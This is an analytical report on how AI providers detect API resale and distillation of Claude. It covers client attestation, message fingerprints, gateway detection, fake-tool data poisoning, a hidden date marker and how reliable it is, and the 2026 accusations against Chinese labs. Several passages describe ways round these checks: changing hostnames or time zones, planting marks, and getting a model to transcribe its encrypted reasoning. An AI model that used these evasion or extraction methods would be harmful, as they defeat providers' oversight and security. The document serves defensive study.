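Source code often doesn't show which of a program's features actually ran. Some features in the leaked files exist only in builds for Anthropic's own staff. Others depend on feature flags, settings that Claude Code fetches from a server when it starts, so Anthropic can switch a feature on or off without releasing a new version. *Transparency & Trust* counts 757 flags, but that is too high because it includes the names of telemetry events. *How Claude Code actually works* counted 784 flag and event names in an earlier version and found that most were events. Anthropic has since added a setting that stops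 Claude Code from fetching flags but leaves telemetry on.

### Client attestation

Client attestation adds a value to a request as evidence that the request came from the genuine client. *Claude Code's Defense in Depth*, the most detailed analysis of these parts of the leak, reports that Claude Code's main program wrote a row of zeros into the attribution block, and lower-level code replaced them with a computed value just before the request left the computer. According to a comment in the leaked source, the server checks this value to confirm that the request came from a real copy of Claude Code. The code that computed the value was part of Anthropic's private version of Bun, the software that runs Claude Code, and was not in the leaked files.

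Anthropic has a commercial reason to want this information. Other coding programs had been connecting to Claude through their users' subscriptions, which are much cheaper for heavy use than paying by the token. Outsiders have imitated the signals that identify Claude Code. A minor site, 2026-aihackers.pages.dev, reports that by 9 January 2026 Anthropic was blocking programs that did so.

Attestation is much less useful against resale. A reseller's customer who has changed the base URL is usually running the real Claude Code, so the attestation value would be genuine. Attestation would help with customers who use another program, unless the gateway supplied its own value.

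It is also not certain that attestation was working. *How Claude Code actually works* reproduces an attribution block from version 2.1.80 that still contains the zeros. It is unclear whether this block came from the program's code or from live traffic recorded through a proxy, since the analysis used both. If it came from live traffic, nothing had replaced the zeros, at least on that connection. Anthropic's current description of the block mentions the version and the fingerprint but no attestation value.

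The operators of the gateways that matter here can read and change the body of a request as easily as its headers. *Claude Code's Defense in Depth* suggests that gateways cannot observe or alter the value because it is in the body, which is wrong for these gateways.

### The message fingerprint

The fingerprint in the attribution block is meant to show whether someone changed the user's message on its way to the server. Claude Code takes three characters from fixed positions in the first message of the conversation and combines them with the client version and a constant stored in the program. It runs the result through SHA-256, a standard hash function that always gives the same output for the same input, and keeps the first three hexadecimal digits. The server can repeat the calculation on the message it receives and compare the two fingerprints.

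Suppose a user types "fix the failing test" and the gateway puts "Answer in Chinese." in front of it. The added text shifts every character the user typed, so the fixed positions now hold different letters, and the result the server computes from them will almost certainly differ from the client's.

It could still match by accident. A hexadecimal digit has 16 possible values, so three of them have 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096. If a gateway changed the sampled characters in 1,000 requests, the expected number of accidental matches would be

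$$\frac{1000}{4096} \approx 0.24$$

About 78 percent of such batches would contain no matches, whereas a thousand untouched requests should all match. An account with no matches in a thousand requests is therefore easy to tell from a normal one, and *Claude Code's Defense in Depth* suggests that Anthropic could look for accounts with unusually high mismatch rates.

The fingerprint is weak evidence about any one request. A match shows only that three characters of the first message are probably unchanged, and that message may be thousands of characters long. If a gateway blanked out a password in the middle of it, the fingerprint would usually still match. A mismatch is more informative, but it could come from a bug or from a company gateway that adds a standing instruction to its employees' messages. The fingerprint function reproduced in *Claude Code's Defense in Depth* also doesn't use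 the system prompt, although the paper lists an injected system prompt among the changes that would cause a mismatch.

This is the best confirmed of the signals in the leak, because Anthropic's documentation now mentions the fingerprint and states that Anthropic and the cloud platforms read the block containing it. A comment in the leaked code also warns developers not to change the method without coordinating with Amazon, Google and Microsoft's services, which suggests that their servers depend on it. Whether anyone actually counts mismatches is unknown. (Before the leak it was not even obvious what the three digits were: *How Claude Code actually works* took them for a model identifier.)

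### Recognising gateways by their replies

Many gateways add headers to the replies they pass back. The leaked code checked for header names used by LiteLLM, Helicone, Portkey, Kong, Braintrust and Cloudflare's AI gateway, and recognised Databricks from the address in the base URL. If Claude Code found a match, it recorded the product's name in its telemetry, which goes directly to Anthropic. *Claude Code's Defense in Depth* found no code that blocked requests after a match. It also describes no flag that would have kept the check switched off, so the check probably ran for anyone who had telemetry on.

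This comes closest to showing where a request went, because it names the software on the other server. *Claude Code's Defense in Depth* interprets it as intelligence-gathering against distillation, since gateways can record traffic on a large scale. The list makes this doubtful, because its seven products are mainstream tools for companies and developers, and it omits one-api and new-api, the programs resellers usually use. An engineer investigating why Claude Code fails behind certain gateways would have drawn up much the same list. The hidden list of domains that arrived with the date marker a few days later targeted resellers much more clearly.

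### Fake tools

Claude Code sends the model a list of the tools it can use, such as tools for reading files and running commands. The leaked code could add a field to a request to have Anthropic's server mix fake tools into this list. The aim was to spoil training data, since a competitor's model trained on recorded Claude Code sessions might learn to call tools that don't exist. The security company Trend Micro also lists this mechanism among the contents of the leak.

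This probably would not have worked against someone recording traffic at a gateway, because the server added the fake tools after the request arrived. The recorded request would contain only the real tools. Evidence of the fake ones would appear in the recording only if Claude mentioned one in its answer or tried to use it. In that case, an honest user might also have seen Claude try to use a tool that wasn't there.

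Unlike the other signals, the field would not have shown Anthropic who sent a request or how it travelled. It was also the most tightly restricted signal, applying only to the terminal version of Claude Code on Anthropic's own service and controlled by a remote flag whose built-in default was "off". No public evidence shows that Anthropic ever turned the flag on. The leak also contained a feature for summarising the text that Claude writes between tool calls, which would have left anyone recording the output with less to train on. *Claude Code's Defense in Depth* found this feature only in the builds for Anthropic's staff.

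### Rewritten conversations and switched accounts

Anthropic documents and uses a stronger check on rewriting. Claude's replies can include "thinking", the model's working before its answer, with a cryptographic signature. Claude Code sends the thinking back with the next request so the model can continue from it. According to Anthropic, the API rejects the thinking if the system prompt, tools or earlier messages differ from those in the request that produced it. Claude Code then removes the old thinking and tries again, so the user may notice nothing, but Anthropic has already received the request that failed the check.

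This covers far more of the conversation than three characters. But a gateway that makes exactly the same change every time should still pass, because the server can compare only the versions it receives.

According to a comment in the leaked code, the signatures are tied to the API key that was in use, and the API rejects them after a change of account. When a user changes accounts within Claude Code, the client removes the old signatures. A reseller's customer, however, stays logged in to the gateway while the gateway moves between accounts in its pool, so the client doesn't detect the change and leaves the signatures in place. The first request on the new account would then contain thinking signed for the old one.

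Anthropic could in principle look for this pattern. A reseller that lost accounts to bans would produce it often, but so would a company gateway that spreads its traffic over several keys. Nobody has published evidence that Anthropic uses these rejections to find resellers.

### What a redirected request lacks

Claude Code openly changes its behaviour when the user sets a custom base URL. Doing so disables Remote Control, which led LegitMichel777 to the date marker. Anthropic now documents this and notes that the feature was already off on the cloud platforms. Claude Code also uses a few diagnostics and default settings only for direct connections, and Anthropic warns gateway operators that these vary by release.

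These differences can reveal a redirected request. From version 2.1.273 onwards, Claude Code sends at least one hint header with every request on a direct connection. If Anthropic receives a request from version 2.1.280 with none of them, either the user turned the headers off or the request came through another server, which is much what the first step of the date marker's code checked for. An attribution block in second place would be a similar clue, since Claude Code always puts it first.

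Anthropic gives an ordinary reason for the hint headers' default, and nothing suggests that it chose the default to catch anyone. A provider could still use the default as a signal, but a gateway operator can remove that signal by turning the headers on for its users and forwarding them.

### Other companies' clients

OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, the closest equivalents to Claude Code, also include their name and version in their requests. Both are open source, so anyone can read how they build a request, and a hidden mark like the one in Claude Code's date line would be much harder to keep secret. The code doesn't show what OpenAI's and Google's servers do with the requests.

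Cursor, a code editor with AI features, works differently because it offers models from several companies. Its client sends requests to Cursor's servers, which assemble the final prompt and pass it to the model's maker. When a Cursor user chooses Claude, Anthropic therefore receives the request from Cursor's servers, and signals from the client go to Cursor first.

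## What does a marked request prove?

Suppose that in June 2026 Anthropic received a Claude Code request with a curly apostrophe and slashes in its date line. To conclude from it that a Chinese AI lab was distilling Claude, Anthropic would have had to establish five things:

1. The user had set the base URL to a hostname on the hidden list.
2. The request travelled through the server with that hostname.
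3. The server's operator was reselling access to Claude.
4. Somebody kept Claude's answers and trained a model on them.
5. A particular company was responsible.

The marker is good evidence of the setting and fair evidence of the route. By itself, it can't establish resale, training or who was responsible.

### From the setting to the route

If the request came from an unmodified client and nobody changed the line on the way, the curly apostrophe shows that the user's base URL contained a listed hostname, but not which one.

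The server with that hostname probably forwarded the request to Anthropic, but a company can set up its network so that a listed hostname leads to one of its own machines. Somebody could also save a marked system prompt from one session and send it later by another route.

The listed server may also be only the first of several. Suppose a customer's base URL points to claude-opus.top, and that server's operator buys access from a larger reseller that owns the Claude accounts. The mark would come from the first server's name, but any account Anthropic banned would belong to the larger reseller.

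Some gateways also add their own prompt to customers' requests. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sent identical requests to Claude Opus 5 through the official API and through commercial gateways. One gateway reported about 59,500 more input tokens than the official API, which is consistent with the coding-client prompt it appeared to add. If an operator made such an added prompt from a saved Claude Code prompt, the date line could carry the mark of the operator's computer, regardless of who sent the request.

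### Where the mark goes

Claude Code writes the mark before it sends the request, and what happens to the request after that depends on the gateway. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code can't tell which upstream a gateway uses.

| What happens to the request | Who receives the mark |
| :- | :- |
| The gateway forwards it to Anthropic unchanged | The gateway and Anthropic |
| The gateway restores the normal punctuation and forwards it | The gateway only |
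| The gateway forwards it to Claude on Amazon Bedrock | The gateway and Amazon |
| The gateway sends it to another company's model | The gateway and that model's host |
| The base URL points directly to another company's model | That company |

The last case is common enough to matter. Some programmers want to use Claude Code with a cheaper model, so they set the base URL to api.deepseek.com. The client then wrote the apostrophe that marks a keyword match and sent it to DeepSeek, so Anthropic received nothing.

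This makes the keyword marks that did reach Anthropic more suspicious. A server with a lab's name in its address had passed a Claude Code prompt on to Claude, which rules out the most innocent explanation, that somebody was using DeepSeek's own model. The forwarded prompt would fit Anthropic's later allegation that Chinese labs forwarded their customers' questions to Claude, but it would also fit an engineer's test server called "deepseek-test" that offers several models.

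Many gateways probably forwarded the mark, at least before anyone knew about it. Two of the 20 gateways that Wu and colleagues audited served one of their models only to a particular coding client. Operators like these have good reason to leave the client's prompt unchanged.

Other resellers would have sent the mark to Anthropic from an unrelated company's account, if they sent it at all. The programmer Willison (2026) notes that some resellers get cheap access by sending requests through companies' unprotected support chatbots. Anthropic receives such a request inside the chatbot's own prompt and from the chatbot owner's account.

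### Resellers that swap the model

A marked request also never reaches Anthropic if a reseller advertises Claude but answers with another company's model. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90 percent off* warns that customers who ask for Claude Opus may get Anthropic's cheaper Sonnet or Haiku models, or Alibaba's Qwen. Anthropic would still receive the requests that the reseller sent to Sonnet or Haiku.

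The audit in which 11 of 24 endpoints failed a fingerprint test also suggested which models customers were getting. At two of the three services that Zhang and colleagues tested, the answers sold as GPT-5 most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model from the Chinese lab Zhipu. At the third, the answers sold as GPT-4o-mini resembled those of a small version of Qwen. On endpoints that the researchers set up themselves, the test wrongly failed honest ones 3 percent of the time. At that rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce fewer than one failure on average, so false failures are a poor explanation for the 11 observed. None of the 24 endpoints was sold as Claude.

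Wu and colleagues tested 20 gateways that sold Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra or both, though they did not establish which gateways had the providers' permission. For each model, they chose 25 questions that the official version usually answered correctly and cheaper models often got wrong, and asked each question five times. Seven of the ten low-price gateways differed in accuracy from the official API on at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the official price or more. At the worst gateway, the model sold as Claude Opus 5 got 41 percent right, while the official model got everything right. Low prices look like a warning sign, but the sample is small. If price made no difference, a gap this large would still appear about 7 percent of the time.

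*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used questions about obscure facts at the edge of what a model knows. A model often gives the same wrong answer to such a question every time, and other models seldom share the mistake. The test flagged 7 of 28 endpoints on six platforms. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined ten commercial gateways and also reported silent substitutions. It tested whether the model could still recall facts from the start of a 25-turn conversation, and recall was less reliable through some gateways. One possible cause is that the gateway drops part of a long prompt, which could also remove a date line.

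A different answer does not always mean a different model. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, found that changing the system prompt or other settings can make the genuine model fail their test. In an early trial by Wu and colleagues, Claude Opus scored 6 out of 40 with an explicit instruction about refusals in its prompt, and 20 out of 40 without it. But the test that Fang and colleagues designed raised no false alarms in 30 runs on genuine models under varied settings.

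A gateway may also swap the model for only some requests. Wu and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra through a gateway that charged official prices, and at first it did as well as the official version. When they repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later, it scored about 25 percentage points lower than the official version. Some of its answers incorrectly gave the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature as not yet awarded, while other answers to the same questions were correct. The gateway may have started sending some requests to an older model. Miao and colleagues point out that a dishonest operator could also recognise the test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

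Small substitutions are especially hard to catch. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test for them. In one setting, an older Qwen model replaced a newer one in 10 percent of requests, and the test detected the swap in only a third of 200-request audits. It did much better with most other substitutes, but it needs the advertised model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on Claude.

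Because of these swaps, a count of marked requests at Anthropic would understate resellers' business. The swaps also make resale weaker evidence of distillation. A lab that bought a reseller's logs might have bought Qwen's answers labeled as Claude's, so even proof of the purchase would not show that the lab had trained on Claude's output.

### Innocent matches

Many of the servers that matched the hidden lists had nothing to do with resale. The catch-all entry "cn" matched servers at Chinese universities and at foreign manufacturers' Chinese branches. Some people who reached Claude through these servers were probably still breaking Anthropic's regional rules.

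The cloud hosting entries were similarly broad. The part of the list that Schmalbach published includes aliyuncs.com and two addresses ending in fcapp.run, which Alibaba's cloud service uses for its customers' programs. A programmer running a private gateway there would have matched, just as a reseller would.

Ordinary words in a hostname could trigger the keyword test. "Moonshot" is an English word for an ambitious project. "Minimax" is a standard method in game-playing programs, and a university group that studies them might well have a server called minimax.example.edu. The keyword "01ai" is short enough to turn up by accident: a company that numbers its machines could call its first AI server gateway01ai.example.com. Yet this keyword does not match 01.ai, the domain of the Chinese lab 01.AI, because of the dot. (An entry on the domain list could still have caught it.)

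The slashes in the date depended on the computer's time zone setting, which doesn't establish the user's nationality. An American engineer visiting Shanghai would get slashes if her laptop updated its time zone automatically, and a Chinese citizen living in Toronto would normally get hyphens. The setting isn't a reliable guide to location either. Rented servers often run on Coordinated Universal Time wherever they are, so an automated distillation job on a server in Shanghai might well have produced hyphens.

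Ten thousand marks would have been hardly better evidence of resale than one, because a company gateway with a listed hostname would produce the same apostrophe in every request from every employee. Slashes add little evidence of resale beyond a curly apostrophe, because employees in Shanghai who used their company's own gateway would usually produce both.

### Training and the company behind it

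A request contains no information about what anyone will do with the answer. A gateway operator can save a copy of each answer and still deliver the original to the customer unchanged. Wu and colleagues list this among the risks that their tests can't detect, although they could see everything the gateways returned. Anthropic has the same problem, because the request it receives and the reply it sends look the same whether or not somebody keeps a copy.

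The marker could not have identified a company either, because it did not record the hostname. Even the full hostname might have misled Anthropic, because anyone who owns a domain can create a subdomain that begins with "deepseek".

An address that ends in a company's domain, such as baidu.com, would be better evidence, because normally only the domain's owner can create one. A baidu.com address would suggest that Baidu ran the server, but not show whether Baidu had decided to collect Claude's answers or a few of its programmers wanted help with their code.

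### Missing and planted marks

The marker was an unauthenticated report from a machine the user controlled, so a plain date line was weak evidence that the user had nothing to hide. Thereallo lists several ways around the check, including changing the hostname, changing the time zone and modifying the program. A reseller could register a new domain for a few dollars, and it would not be on the list in a version of Claude Code that had already been released.

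Some ordinary setups also produced no mark. If a customer reached a reseller through LiteLLM on her own laptop, her base URL would have shown only "localhost". A gateway that accepts requests in Amazon's format uses a separate setting, ANTHROPIC_BEDROCK_BASE_URL, which the published code does not read. A lab that sends its questions with its own script doesn't run Claude Code.

Thereallo concludes that the marker mostly punished "normal developers doing weird but legitimate things", because serious adversaries could easily avoid it. This is more convincing for the period after 30 June than for the period before, when resellers' customers had little reason to disguise an address they had copied from a set of instructions. Even after disclosure, a lab with hundreds of programmers would have to make sure they all used the workaround, and one person who forgot could reveal the route.

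People could also plant marks, because the line contained no signature or secret. Anyone who could send requests from an account could add a curly apostrophe to the date. An employee with a grudge could have made an employer's account look like a reseller's. A gateway that converted straight apostrophes to curly ones could add the mark by accident. No public evidence shows that anyone deliberately planted a mark, but Anthropic could not have ruled it out from the line alone.

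Client attestation would have helped only a little, because the genuine client would still take the base URL and time zone from the user's settings. The employee could run a program on his own laptop under a listed hostname and point Claude Code at it, and the genuine client would then mark his requests.

### How likely is resale, given a mark?

The answer depends on how common resale is and how often legitimate sessions get marked. Anthropic has published neither figure, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose Anthropic receives 1,000,000 sessions from users with a custom base URL, and 2 percent of them are resale. The client marks 60 percent of the resale sessions and 3 percent of the rest.

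| | Marked | Unmarked | Total |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| Resale | 12,000 | 8,000 | 20,000 |
| Other use | 29,400 | 950,600 | 980,000 |
| Total | 41,400 | 958,600 | 1,000,000 |

A resale session is 20 times as likely as any other to be marked. But innocent sessions are so much more numerous that most of the marked ones are innocent. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a marked session is resale is

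$$P(\text{resale} \mid \text{mark}) = \frac{0.60 \times 0.02}{0.60 \times 0.02 + 0.03 \times 0.98} = \frac{12{,}000}{41{,}400} \approx 0.29$$

Now suppose that somebody publishes the list. Resellers change their domains, and the share of resale sessions with a mark falls from 60 to 5 percent. Innocent users change nothing, because they have no reason to. There are now 1,000 marked resale sessions and still 29,400 marked innocent ones:

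$$\frac{1{,}000}{30{,}400} \approx 0.03$$

A marked session is then only slightly more likely to be resale than a random session, which has a 2 percent chance.

These results depend heavily on how common resale is. If 20 percent of the original sessions were resale instead of 2 percent, a mark before disclosure would raise the probability of resale to about 83 percent. Anthropic may have had private evidence that resale was this common among sessions with custom base URLs, but no outsider knows whether it did.

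Anthropic could have estimated the rate of innocent marks by counting them among customers it had already verified. Fang and colleagues took a similar precaution when they tested gateways. They first measured how often the genuine model's answers differed from its own earlier ones. Because a false accusation can harm an honest business, they flagged a gateway only if its answers differed significantly more often than that.

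### Bans and investigations

With the first set of invented numbers, automatically blocking every marked session would stop 12,000 resale sessions and 29,400 others. After disclosure, it would stop 1,000 resale sessions and the same 29,400 others. Some of the others might break Anthropic's regional rules, but the mark does not show which.

Wrong bans would also tend to do more damage than correct ones. A reseller that loses an account can use others in its pool, while a company that loses its only account may have to stop work. Even when a mark correctly indicates resale, the account may belong to someone whose key was stolen or who runs an unprotected chatbot.

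A mark is more useful for deciding which sessions to investigate. In the first example, a reviewer who looked only at marked sessions would have 41,400 to check instead of a million, and those would include 60 percent of the resale sessions. About 29 percent of the marked sessions would be resale, compared with 2 percent of all sessions.

The reviewer could then look for separate evidence on Anthropic's servers, such as a payment card already linked to banned accounts. Suppose this evidence is 30 times as common in resale sessions as in others, whether or not they are marked. Finding it in a marked session would raise the probability of resale from 29 percent to about 92 percent. After disclosure, the same evidence would raise it from 3 percent to only about 50 percent, so a ban would still be wrong about half the time.

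## How do providers trace traffic that passes through other servers?

A gateway replaces the user's account and network address with its own, and it may also delete the client's headers and markers. It still has to pass on the question, because the model needs that to answer. The provider can also see when each request arrives, how the sending account pays, and which other accounts have used the same card or server.

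These traces can link thousands of accounts to one reseller. Identifying which of the reseller's customers sent a request is harder, and providers have published much less about how they do it.

### What survives an intermediary

Suppose a lab wants a million worked answers about data analysis and buys access from a reseller with 20,000 Claude accounts. The reseller's gateway spreads the work evenly, so each account sends 50 of the lab's questions along with, say, 950 from students and programmers. Someone comparing all 20,000 accounts would find a million prompts built to the same pattern, even though the thousand requests from any one account would look varied.

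In February 2026, Anthropic described a proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. It also published an approximation of a prompt it had seen many times, which tells Claude to act as "an expert data analyst" and show "complete and transparent reasoning". One such prompt is harmless, but Anthropic treats it as a sign of distillation when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

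Thousands of accounts can send the same prompt for an innocent reason, such as when a start-up sells a data analysis tool and its customers enter their own API keys. But those customers would normally pay with their own cards and work at different hours. The accounts that Anthropic linked to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. Anthropic thought this was load balancing, which spreads requests over many accounts so that the work goes faster and no account stands out.

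The joint NSA, CISA and FBI advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) recommends a few more signals, including heavy use relative to the subscription price and new accounts that reach their maximum usage immediately. Both fit resellers, who have paid for a quota and want to sell all of it, but they also fit a programmer who buys a plan to run several agents overnight.

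Shared servers and payment cards usually lead a provider to the reseller before its customers. In one biology case, Anthropic traced an account's logins to proxies that a banned account farm had also used. The account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One customer spent about an hour drafting a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes the smallpox virus. Every customer used the same account and address, so Anthropic presumably relied on the content of the messages to separate that hour from the rest.

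Some of the accounts that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so knowing which pool an account belongs to doesn't show which lab sent a given request.

The content of a prompt can sometimes help identify who sent it through a gateway. A lab's engineers may ask Claude for help with internal code, and the gateway will forward that code with the question. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and monitor its training runs. Prompts from coding tools can also contain usernames in file paths, or the email address that Claude Code adds to its system prompt. Someone could fake these details, as they could the date marker, but faking weeks of a lab's internal engineering work would be much harder.

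### The February 2026 accusations

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed each campaign "with high confidence" using IP addresses, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same actors.

| Lab | Exchanges | Abilities targeted | Specific evidence given |
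| :- | -: | :- | :- |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, politically safe replies | Coordinated traffic, shared payment methods, metadata traced to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision | Metadata that matched public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, tool use | Metadata, infrastructure, timing that matched its public product plans |

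MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the total and DeepSeek for about 1 percent, although DeepSeek is the best known of the three.

DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which produces worked solutions for a student model to imitate. Other prompts asked Claude to grade answers against a list of criteria. A lab can use these grades in reinforcement learning, where the student tries a problem many times and training makes its high-scoring attempts more likely.

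Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This looks like one operator changing a setting for thousands of accounts, though unrelated users can also switch within a day if their client or gateway makes the new model the default. Anthropic has not published how fast its other customers switched, so it is unclear how unusual this was.

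The average account was not very busy:

$$\frac{16{,}000{,}000}{24{,}000} \approx 670 \text{ exchanges}$$

A small repair in Claude Code can take dozens of exchanges, so a programmer could reach 670 exchanges with twenty or thirty such repairs. Anthropic did not say how long the campaigns lasted, so outsiders can't work out a daily rate. Usage also varied widely around the average. Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts for 3.4 million exchanges, which is about 3,400 per account even if there were 999 accounts.

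### Alibaba and the September report

Anthropic made its next accusation in a letter to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren dated 10 June, which Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. Anthropic wrote that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI lab, Qwen, had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters.

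In September, Anthropic raised Alibaba's total to over 151 million exchanges and described campaigns by six other labs:

| Lab | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Main method alleged |
| :- | -: | :- | :- |
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | Adding an instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July | Forwarding its own customers' requests to Claude and saving replies |
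| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | The same |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | Recording Claude's reasoning, then having Claude clean it for training |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | Replaying its customers' saved sessions through Claude |
| SenseTime | Not given | Not given | Buying transcripts from data vendors |
| MiniMax | Not given | Not given | Running a proxy service through a shell company |

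The totals cover different lengths of time. Moonshot's is larger, but DeepSeek's averages about 860,000 exchanges a day, more than three times Moonshot's rate.

The two Alibaba figures are also hard to reconcile. The letter's count averages 640,000 exchanges a day. To reach 151 million by the end of July, Alibaba would have needed at least 2.2 million a day after 5 June. Either the campaign more than tripled in intensity, or Anthropic later traced more accounts to Alibaba, or both.

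Alibaba's added instruction was the same in every request, so Anthropic could search for it. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. If the same instruction appears in a new set of accounts just after a ban, the provider has a good reason to link the two sets.

Moonshot used 5,380 accounts to forward almost 300,000 customer requests over ten days. DeepSeek was more selective. It searched incoming requests for text that identified coding tools such as Claude Code, tagged the users, and forwarded some of their requests to Claude Opus. Someone who had switched Claude Code to DeepSeek to save money might still have received Claude's answers. If DeepSeek was already doing this in June and left the prompts intact, the prompts would have reached Anthropic with the apostrophe that the date marker uses to indicate a lab keyword.

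A provider can test a claim of forwarding fairly directly. For example, it could ask Moonshot's Kimi model a question containing a random phrase and check whether the phrase arrived at the provider's own servers a few seconds later. Anthropic's report does not mention such a test.

Purchased transcripts are the hardest to trace. SenseTime's purchases may not have left any trace on Anthropic's servers, because the original customers had already sent the requests. Anthropic doesn't explain how it learned of the purchases, but it may have done so from SenseTime's own use of Claude. In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) also considers direct attacks easier to stop than the purchase of other people's conversations.

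### What OpenAI and Google reported

Suspicions about DeepSeek began before Anthropic's accusations. Just Security reports that Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek extracting large volumes of data through OpenAI's API as early as 2024. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* reports that OpenAI told US lawmakers in February 2026 that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had used methods to get around its access restrictions. Google documented similar attempts against Gemini that month and said distillation attacks had increased over the previous year.

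OpenAI gave more detail about a campaign in July 2026. Providers usually hide a model's full reasoning because it is valuable for training, but they may return an encrypted copy for use in the next request. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* explains that the operators copied this encrypted reasoning into a new conversation and got the model to write it out as plain text, without breaking the encryption.

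Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI found low-level activity from 1 July. On 24 and 25 July it saw 16,000 prompts that fit the extraction pattern, sent by 4,000 users. By 28 July, when it stopped the campaign, it had counted 15,000 suspicious users. OpenAI linked a "core cluster" to people working on behalf of Moonshot but was unsure whether all the activity was connected.

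Anthropic had described nearly the same method in its September report and attributed it to Moonshot and DeepSeek. Two providers have therefore accused Moonshot of using the same unusual method, which is stronger evidence than either accusation alone but weaker than two independent investigations would be, because the companies share information about these campaigns.

The published figures allow a comparison of how busy the average account was:

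| Campaign | Exchanges or prompts | Accounts or users | Days | Average per account per day |
| :- | -: | -: | -: | -: |
| Alibaba, as described in June | 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | 45 | 26 |
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 1 | About 860 |
| Moonshot, forwarded requests | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | Under 6 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 | About 13 |
| OpenAI's case, 24 and 25 July | 16,000 | 4,000 | 2 | 2 |

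A limit of 500 requests a day would have caught the average account only at Alibaba's peak, and would also have caught some programmers running several agents. OpenAI's case involved only two matching prompts per user per day, but in them users pasted encrypted reasoning into a new conversation and asked the model to transcribe it, which few ordinary customers do.

### The "stronger mitigations"

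When Shihipar explained the date marker's removal, he said Anthropic had "landed stronger mitigations" but did not name them. Anthropic has since listed several defences, and their dates narrow down which ones he could have meant.

The most likely candidate is a set of classifiers, models that detect requests that look like attempts to extract training data. Anthropic strengthened them when it launched Claude Fable 5, which was available by 12 June. Anthropic had begun identity checks in April. It can require them when it detects signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. By July at the latest, Claude's reasoning was also being summarised before it was shown.

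Two other measures came too late to be what Shihipar meant. Anthropic introduced its check on rewritten conversations for new API accounts with Fable 5.1. *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar et al., 2026) reports that Claude models released from August onwards also watermark their text.

新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese report on OpenAI's statement of 20 November, describes OpenAI's test of how much hidden reasoning helps a distiller. OpenAI trained copies of one student model on either the teacher's full reasoning or the summaries and final answers that users see. The students trained on the full reasoning generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests. Hiding reasoning therefore makes distillation less effective, although Chang and colleagues cite research in which expanding summaries into artificial reasoning recovered much of the benefit.

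OpenAI also used six AI models as attackers to measure how often attacks could extract the reasoning. The average success rate fell from 54.0 percent against GPT-6 Astra to 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026).

That is a large improvement, but distillers can make many attempts. Anthropic describes one lab that sent over 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique, and then used the few techniques that worked in a larger attack. At a success rate of 0.2 percent, 12,000 attempts would still succeed about 24 times. The provider would have to notice those successes and block the techniques before the lab used them at scale.

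Anthropic and OpenAI now try to remove groups of accounts together. Anthropic says it tries to trace suspicious proxy traffic to an organisation instead of banning accounts one at a time. According to 新智元, OpenAI bans thousands to tens of thousands of coordinated accounts a week and removes whole networks when it finds them. This stops a reseller from switching to its next account, but a provider that links accounts by mistake could close many legitimate ones.

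The joint advisory recommends subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers to make the data less useful. This is riskier because a wrongly suspected customer could get worse answers without ever finding out. The advisory also warns that Chinese companies run quality checks designed to detect such countermeasures, so distillers might notice the changes before an innocent customer did.

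### Sharing information between companies

A lab can spread one campaign over several providers, leaving each with only part of the evidence. Anthropic says Zhipu built hacking challenges from public data on software flaws, had another US company's model solve them, and used Claude mainly to grade the solutions.

Anthropic shares technical indicators with other labs, cloud companies and authorities. OpenAI has shared information about the July campaign with groups including the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. Neither company has published exactly what it shares. Payment card fingerprints, email patterns and server addresses would help link accounts without revealing customers' conversations.

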